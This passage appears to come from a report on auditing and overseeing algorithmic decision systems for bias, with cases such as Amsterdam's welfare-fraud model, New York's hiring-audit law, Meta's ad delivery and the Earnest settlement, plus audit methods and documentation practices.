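The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and held two more meetings, but did not persuade its members. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website that documents the city's research, the council also objected to treating year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and other variables but carried on with the project.

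Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the project had problems that no technical change could fix. For example, he warned that equalising results by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. He also questioned whether a government should use records of past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the city was about to start the live trial.

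#### The first bias and the correction

The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all people in each group. The table compares this measure with three others for the original model, using figures from Lighthouse Reports.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
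| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose a measure meant to spread needless investigations evenly, and by that measure the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The last measure showed a bias against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of their flags were wrong.

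To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

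The developers then changed the weights of the training examples, much as the reweighing method in AI Fairness 360 does. If a past application had merited investigation, they gave it less weight when the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more when the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not merited investigation. The gap by nationality largely disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

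However, the correction had side effects. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the proportion of wrong flags grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation also grew substantially. The city had not checked the results for parents.

#### The live trial and the decision to stop

The city tried the corrected model on new applications between April and August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports says the trial began in June. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, the reverse of both gaps in the first test.

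The sources disagree about whether the model was otherwise useful. The journalists found that it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. According to openresearch.amsterdam and Çapkurt, the city concluded in its own evaluation that the model selected cases more effectively than the old method. The journalists' accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the trial. If they did not, the city had no current figures to compare the model with.

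Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the cut-off does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the trial because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Some of the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

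#### Whether the oversight worked

The trial let the city discover the problem before adopting the model permanently, and a politician with the power to stop the model did so against its developers' wishes. The city also gave journalists its code and helped them test it. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

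Critics can point out that the Participation Council had warned of discrimination 20 months earlier, and that the city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applicants. The council objected mainly to the model's purpose, so removing a few variables could not resolve its objection. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

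Stopping the model also returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, pointed out that this was also a choice to use a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

Çapkurt criticises the alderman's reason for stopping, arguing that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. Agreeing on a maximum gap and a minimum number of cases before the trial would have given him firmer grounds for stopping or continuing.

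### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

Before a trial, the testers can calculate how many people they need from each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

Suppose the hiring software passes 80% of qualified applicants from group A, and the employer wants to know whether the rate for group B has fallen to 70%. The employer needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290, qualified applicants from each group. Since 30% of B's applicants are qualified, that means about 970 applications from B. The last column of the table assumes that 100 people from B apply each month.

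| True-positive rates, A and B | Qualified applicants needed per group | Applications needed from B | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 260 | 3 months |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 970 | 10 months |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 3,600 | 3 years |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. An employer of this size could therefore use software with a five-point gap for years before it had enough cases to detect the gap reliably.

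The same arithmetic suggests that Amsterdam's trial was too small to establish the bias against women or rule it out. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the 1,582 applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. To detect such a gap reliably, the city would have needed about 2,750 applicants of each sex, three and a half times as many as it had.

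### A monitoring plan for the hiring software

The employer needs to settle its plan before release, starting with the gaps it accepted when it approved the software. It can then look for changes from that baseline. The table gives one possible plan.

| What the employer compares across groups | When | What triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Types of applicant and missing information | Weekly | A marked difference from the test data |
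| Share of applicants the software passes | Monthly | A statistically significant fall in one group's relative rate, two months running |
| Recruiters' overrides | Quarterly | A pattern that a blind second reading does not justify |
| True-positive rates | When there are enough cases | A gap above the agreed tolerance |

True-positive rates take the most work to measure, because the employer finds out how well the people it hires perform but not how those it rejects would have performed. To estimate how many qualified applicants the software missed, recruiters have to read a random sample of all applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the software's recommendation. The employer should also repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the software or a manager changes the pass mark.

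Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the employer tests one gap every month at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 3%, but delays the response to a real problem by at least a month. A very large gap should therefore trigger an immediate investigation.

A small employer may never have enough applicants of its own to test for bias. The software company could combine results from many customers, although EU law restricts the sharing of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Faced with a similar obstacle, journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent their tests to Amsterdam, which ran them on applicants' records and returned only totals for each group. The software company could do the same with employers, provided the groups were large enough that nobody could identify individuals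 from the totals. But it would have to trust the employers to run the tests correctly, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The plan should name someone who can suspend the software without waiting for the next meeting of the review board. The head of human resources could do this, unless they are under pressure to fill vacancies quickly. A smaller problem might only require recruiters to read every rejected application while engineers investigate. A large gap, or several credible complaints about the same fault, could justify suspending the software before the cause is known.

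From December 2027 the EU AI Act will require deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to monitor them, and to suspend them if they have reason to believe the systems endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Dutch data-protection authority advised in October 2024 that public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions, one of which is to check periodically whether discrimination is occurring despite their precautions. Çapkurt doubts that the five conditions are enough to make profiling lawful, but she does not dispute the value of repeated checks.

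### How often hospitals test the models they use

American hospitals provide some of the best figures on local testing, because a national survey covers it. Most of them use models built by others. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 80% had models from their electronic health records supplier, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves.

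A *Health Affairs* study of the 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey found that 61% of those with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy but only 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. MedTech Dive reports that the hospitals ran these tests on their own data. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to report such tests than those that relied on their records supplier, and hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to report them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Patients need these tests more when a model is bought in, because the hospital then knows less about how it will perform on its own population.

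The figures from Chang and colleagues show that testing became more thorough the following year.

| Hospitals that evaluated their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| After introduction, at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
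| After introduction, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

The *Health Affairs* study and this table differ greatly on 2023, apparently because the study counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. By that standard, 43% of hospitals with predictive AI still did not report testing for bias in 2024. About half of these (21% of all hospitals with predictive AI) answered that they did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

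The true rates may be lower, because only about half of the hospitals responded and those that did reported on their own conduct. The published results don't show which groups the hospitals compared, how many patients they tested or whether they changed anything afterwards. A hospital that once compared a model's results for men and women could count as having evaluated it for bias.

Two-thirds of the hospitals with predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one person or group. Sharing accountability can provide an independent check, but each person or group may assume that another will act. The survey did not cover who could switch a model off.

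### Withdrawing a system

Before releasing hiring software, an employer should decide what will replace it if it fails, and test the replacement for bias too. If recruiters would go back to reading every application, the employer needs to know whether it has enough recruiters and how their selection rates differ between groups of applicants. Otherwise managers may keep a faulty system because they have no workable alternative, or replace it with something less fair.

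Switching off the software does not help the people it has already rejected. If the employer finds that a faulty update made the software miss qualified applicants from group B, recruiters can reread the applications the software rejected since the update and invite anyone suitable if the job is still open. The employer should also tell the software company, because other customers may have installed the same update.

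A system's scores can remain in use after the system is switched off. The Dutch benefits agency switched off its risk model in July 2020, but according to Çapkurt, officials had already passed its scores to a fraud team, used them to train other models, and used them in joint investigations with other public bodies. In ten of these investigations, the agency put forward 561 suspicious addresses, 56 of them solely because of the risk score. When PwC tried to trace the consequences in 2023, it could not establish whether officials had emailed scores to outsiders or, in many cases, whether a score had led them to stop someone's benefits. An organisation that records where it sends each score can find the people affected and tell recipients to stop using the score.

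## Independent audits and outside supervision

An organisation that finds bias in its own system may have to delay a product or admit that it broke the law, so it has reasons not to look very hard. Its internal auditors, an outside firm it hires, investigators it did not invite, or a regulator can also check the system. The table shows how their positions usually differ.

| | Who chooses the question | What they can examine | Who pays | Who sees the result |
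|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | Code, data, documents and staff | The organisation | Its managers, sometimes its directors |
| Commissioned outside audit | The organisation, or a law that requires the audit | What the organisation or its supplier hands over | The organisation | The organisation, and the public if a law requires it |
| Investigation without permission | The investigators | The system's outputs and public documents | Newsrooms, universities or charities | Usually everyone |
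| Supervision by a regulator | The regulator, within its legal powers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or the regulated industry | The regulator and the organisation, and the public if there is a case |

When a company uses software to screen job applicants, its own auditors can read the code and question the engineers, but managers decide whether anyone else sees the audit report. An outside firm may be freer to criticise, though it will want the company to hire it again. A journalist can test the software without the company's permission by submitting CVs that differ only in a trait such as sex or race, and can publish the results, but cannot see the training data. A regulator can demand that data if the law allows, as examiners of American lenders do, but needs engineers who can interpret it.

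### An internal audit method from 2020

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a widely cited method for auditing a system while a company is still building it. Outsiders had carried out the best-known audits at the time, including a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Outsiders could test only the finished product, usually after it had affected people.

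In this method, a dedicated team of employees audits the product before launch. The team works alongside the developers, so in a company with three lines its role is closer to the checking unit's than to internal audit's. The audit has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
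| Mapping | Find out who is building what, and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the developers' records are complete | Checklist, descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

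The auditors also list the ways the product could fail, using a technique from aerospace engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. They begin the list during mapping, use it to choose their tests, and update it with the results. The design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, contains the documents from every stage so that somebody can later reconstruct why the company made each decision.

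Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that about 78% of the people in its training data are 45 or younger, and that the booth may not work for people who smile less, including some autistic people. They might recommend more varied data and a button that lets customers choose whether to use the feature. The other product helps officials screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might cancel the project after the audit. Since both cases are hypothetical, they do not show whether a real company would give up a paying client on its auditors' advice.

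The method also does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues expected engineers to ask for a threshold and hoped the field would develop standards like those in safety engineering. They acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit could become a way of managing the company's reputation.

Later work has tried to make audits more independent and more uniform. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings published and auditors possibly accredited. In 2024, Lam and colleagues, several of them from the auditing firm BABL AI, adapted financial auditing so that an auditor checks a company's claims about its AI system against criteria fixed in advance and then gives an opinion. Ojewale and colleagues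 catalogued hundreds of auditing tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating models but far fewer for discovering harms or making companies act on the results.

Internal audit has also entered the management standards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to audit its own management of AI at planned intervals.

### What New York City requires

In July 2023 New York became the first city to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

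The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the supplier during the audit. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and the adverse impact ratio for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required calculations do not cover age or disability.

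For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The resulting ratio can differ greatly from the ratio at the employer's pass mark. In the earlier example, group A averaged 62 points and group B averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 20. If the groups are equally large, the median is 58 and the published ratio is 0.73. If the employer's pass mark is 80, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.53.

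The law sets no minimum ratio. If A and B were racial groups, the employer whose software passes 52% of A and 31% of B would have to publish a ratio of 0.60, but this law would let it keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence. The fine for breaking the city's law is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

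Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this.

### How many employers published an audit

Four months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After their own checks and a follow-up survey, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

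These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software in different ways, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean a breach of the law, a tool outside its scope, or no tool at all.

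An employer whose audit suggests bias has a financial reason not to publish it. A year of daily fines would total at most about $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Published audits therefore probably show less bias than unpublished ones.

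### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The two results can be reconciled because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, some of them for very small groups, so it may well include one low ratio even when most are high.

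Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose a tool selects 520 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.96. If it also rejected 200 people who did not state their group, and all of them belonged to B, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for each published ratio and found that 70% could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8.

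The rules permit invented test data when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case, the scores came from a random-number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats people. Other employers used pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

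One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point. An employer might reasonably read such a report as clearing the software of bias, although its figures could not support that conclusion.

### Weak enforcement and a new commissioner

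The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law largely by responding to complaints. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites people to report employers that have skipped the audit, but applicants who were never told about a tool are unlikely to do so.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. He reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and that three-quarters of his auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller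 called enforcement "ineffective".

The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They expect stricter enforcement, although their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) gives the prediction some independent support, describing more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, with more money and staff, under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner early in 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was also preparing a broader strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

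Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not make them more informative unless the city also changed what auditors have to calculate.

### How a tool can pass an audit and still disadvantage a group

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One supplier, pymetrics, processed all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from other people in its database, then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend.

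Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by the supplier had reached the same conclusion.

The researchers then tested each position separately, counting a problem only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

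| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Because these positions attracted many applicants, a tenth of the positions accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The researchers had also adjusted for false positives from running hundreds of tests. Without that adjustment, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

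In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana illustrates the pattern with the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs. The invented figures below show how this works when 1,000 people from each group apply.

| Job | Passed from A | Passed from B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 504 of 800 (63%) | 1.05 |
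| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 584 of 1,000 (58%) | 0.97 |

An auditor who saw only the last row would find nothing wrong, even though an applicant from B has a much worse chance of getting a finance job. The good result for warehouse work does not help someone applying for a job in finance.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that does not exist in any single job. Suppose the software passes 70% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, regardless of group, and that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. If 800 people from A apply for warehouse work and 200 for finance, while B has the reverse split, the software passes 620 people from A and 380 from B, a ratio of 0.61. The employer would then have to explain a disparity that comes entirely from which jobs people applied for.

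The official example in New York's rules combines applicants from several employers, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators and auditors should measure each position separately. US employment guidelines already take this approach. But many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, so a useful audit would report both the separate and the combined results and state which positions had too few applicants to judge.

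The study covers one supplier that used games, so its figures may not apply to software that reads CVs. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers did not know who would have done the job well, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, so they could not say whether any employer had broken the law. But adverse impact is enough to justify an investigation, and it occurred even though the supplier said it tried to remove bias from every model.

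They also found a problem that no audit of a single employer could reveal. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent. A person rejected by one of the supplier's models is more likely to be rejected by its other models.

This research was possible because the supplier provided its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. Few companies do this, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may make other companies less willing. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU does with very large online platforms.

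Even a position-by-position audit examines only the software. A fair result from one tool does not guarantee a fair result from the whole process, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency.

### Facebook's job adverts

Researchers and campaigners discovered bias in Facebook's advertising without the company's help. They bought adverts, left the audience open to everyone, and used the figures Facebook gives advertisers to see who had been shown the adverts. A 2019 study in the United States found skewed delivery of job and housing adverts, and investigators later found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands.

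In 2021 Imana and colleagues tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why job adverts reach men and women unequally. They advertised similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. Facebook showed an advert for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, to relatively more men than a similar advert for Instacart, where more drivers were women. The two jobs required much the same qualifications, so qualifications could not explain the difference. They found no such skew on LinkedIn.

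In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex, according to Napolitano. The French equalities regulator issued its own ruling that October, and both bodies acted after an investigation by Global Witness. In France, Meta defended its system by comparing it to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison suits job adverts less well than adverts for sports goods, because readers can choose a different magazine, but a woman who is never shown a mechanic's vacancy does not know that she has missed it.

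Neither body can fine Meta, so the rulings depend on the company's cooperation or on later action in court.

### Meta's agreement with the US Justice Department

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the company's algorithms used protected characteristics to decide who saw housing adverts. Meta settled the same day. It agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and, more importantly, to change how it delivers adverts and let an outside reviewer check the results.

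Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. The system makes this comparison while the advert is running and adjusts delivery if the gap is too large. It estimates race from names and locations with BISG, the method American lenders use.

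The parties agreed on targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered by the target when measured by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consultancy, verified the figures. Meta had to give Guidehouse the information it needed, and a federal court could settle disputes over access. The agreement was due to run until June 2026. Meta also said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts in the United States, which makes its position in Europe harder to defend on technical grounds.

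The targets gave the reviewer something definite to check, but they also determined what Meta had to improve. In a 2025 study, Imana and colleagues bought adverts to test the system from outside and found that it reduced the gaps. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The agreement counted views instead of individuals and allowed Meta to narrow a gap by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group. A company can therefore meet a numerical target without giving the disadvantaged group more opportunities.

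### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

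Earnest agreed to stop these practices and to set up much of the internal oversight that large banks already have. It has to:

- adopt written policies for developing, using and monitoring its models;
- give a team responsibility for overseeing its algorithms;
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data and test results;
- test its lending models for unfair bias every year, and when certain changes or complaints occur;
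- report to the attorney general on its compliance.

The Meta agreement specified a result and let the company decide how to achieve it, while the Earnest settlement mainly specifies a process. A process is easier to apply to a lender whose models will change, but it depends more on how carefully the attorney general's staff read the reports. The Earnest settlement also shows that a state can require such testing while federal regulators are withdrawing from it. In both cases, the government acted only after the company had allegedly harmed people, and each settlement binds only one company.

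### Self-assessment or compulsory outside audits

The EU AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. A company that sells hiring, credit or education software in Europe assesses for itself whether it meets the Act's requirements, although some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Napolitano adds that providers can declare that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk.

One practical argument for this approach is that the company's engineers know the system best and can correct it before release, while an outside auditor may arrive after the main decisions and see only what the company provides. Audit costs are also a heavier burden for small firms. Few auditors have long experience with AI, and the Act's preamble gives this as a reason for limiting outside assessment at first. New York's experience gives the sceptics some support, since independent audits required by law there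 produced reports based on random numbers and missing data.

The argument for outside audits is that a company has an interest in choosing an easy metric, a generous tolerance and a favourable sample. Its own staff may know this and still be unable to stop a release, whereas an outside auditor does not depend on the product manager for promotion. The audits of Facebook also suggest that some companies will dispute a bias that several independent teams have measured.

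New York's law is not a fair test of this argument, because the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how factories obtained their compulsory environmental audits. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more accurately, and the factories reduced their pollution.

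Bias is harder to measure than smoke, and a second auditor might disagree about the right metric. But much of what went wrong in New York did not involve difficult judgements. A regulator could assign an auditor to the hiring company, require the auditor to report results for each job at the employer's actual pass mark, and forbid a verdict when the demographic groups of most applicants are unknown. Auditing every small provider this way might cost too much. The regulator could instead recheck a random sample of self-assessments, so every provider would know that someone might repeat its tests.

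## Internal records and public registers

A regulator who wants to repeat a company's fairness tests needs to know which version of the software the company tested, whose applications it used and what limit it applied. A manager who takes over the product or a lawyer for a rejected applicant needs the same information. If nobody recorded it at the time, they have to rely on the memories of people who may have left the company or may not want to talk about it.

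### A record of one decision

Software engineers have long kept short records of important choices. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard popularised a format of a page or two per decision, covering its context and consequences. A decision about bias needs more detail, because a later reader will want to know what the organisation refused to do as well as what it did. Using the earlier test results, the company that makes the hiring software might record its release like this:

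| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release of version 2.3, 14 September 2026 |
| Purpose | Choose which applicants for warehouse jobs a recruiter will interview |
| Rejected purposes | Choosing staff for promotion, because we have no test data for it |
| Constraints | No age, sex or postcode as inputs; employers may not change the pass mark |
| Metric | True-positive rate, because the main risk is that qualified people from group B miss an interview |
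| Tolerance | 5 percentage points; the product director set this on 1 June, before testing |
| Results | 80% in both groups (48 of 60 and 24 of 30), margin of error about 18 points; selection rates 52% and 31%; precision 92% and 77% |
| Not tested | Disability, for lack of data |
| Rejected alternative | A lower pass mark for group B, because it would be disparate treatment |
| Dissent | Head of testing: the sample is too small to show a gap below 5 points, so we should wait |
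| Approval | Review board, four votes to one, on condition that recruiters read every rejected application |
| Next review | When 500 qualified people from each group have applied, or on 1 March 2027 if that comes first |

The two dates show that the director set the tolerance before anyone saw a result. If a customer later asks for software to pick staff for promotion, the sales team can find out that the company refused this use and why. Without the dissent, a reader might take the equal rates as a clear pass.

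Anyone who finds a mistake in the record should add a dated correction and leave the original in place. The entry can point to longer documents, such as the bias profile in the draft European standard.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, whom it represents, who labelled it and which uses they advise against. Datasheets are mainly for developers deciding whether to train a model on the data. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset, and 11 of them also received a datasheet. Those 11 raised ethical problems earlier and more often. The sample was small, and the engineers were thinking aloud for a researcher,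 but the experiment is some evidence that developers read such documents and notice more ethical problems because of them.

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, most of them at Google, then introduced model cards in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, and breaks down its test results by group and by combinations of groups. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that the model was unusually likely to label older men as smiling when they were not. Many later cards omit this kind of result. Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers usually completed the section on training but seldom those on limitations and evaluation.

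A product often combines several models with filters and instructions, so companies began to publish system cards that cover the whole product. Meta issued one for Instagram's feed in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish them with major models, and both companies' 2025 cards included results on BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering. One BBQ item describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks who was uncomfortable with the technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A good score is reassuring to someone who wants a general assistant, but an employer can learn little from it about how the model would rank real CVs.

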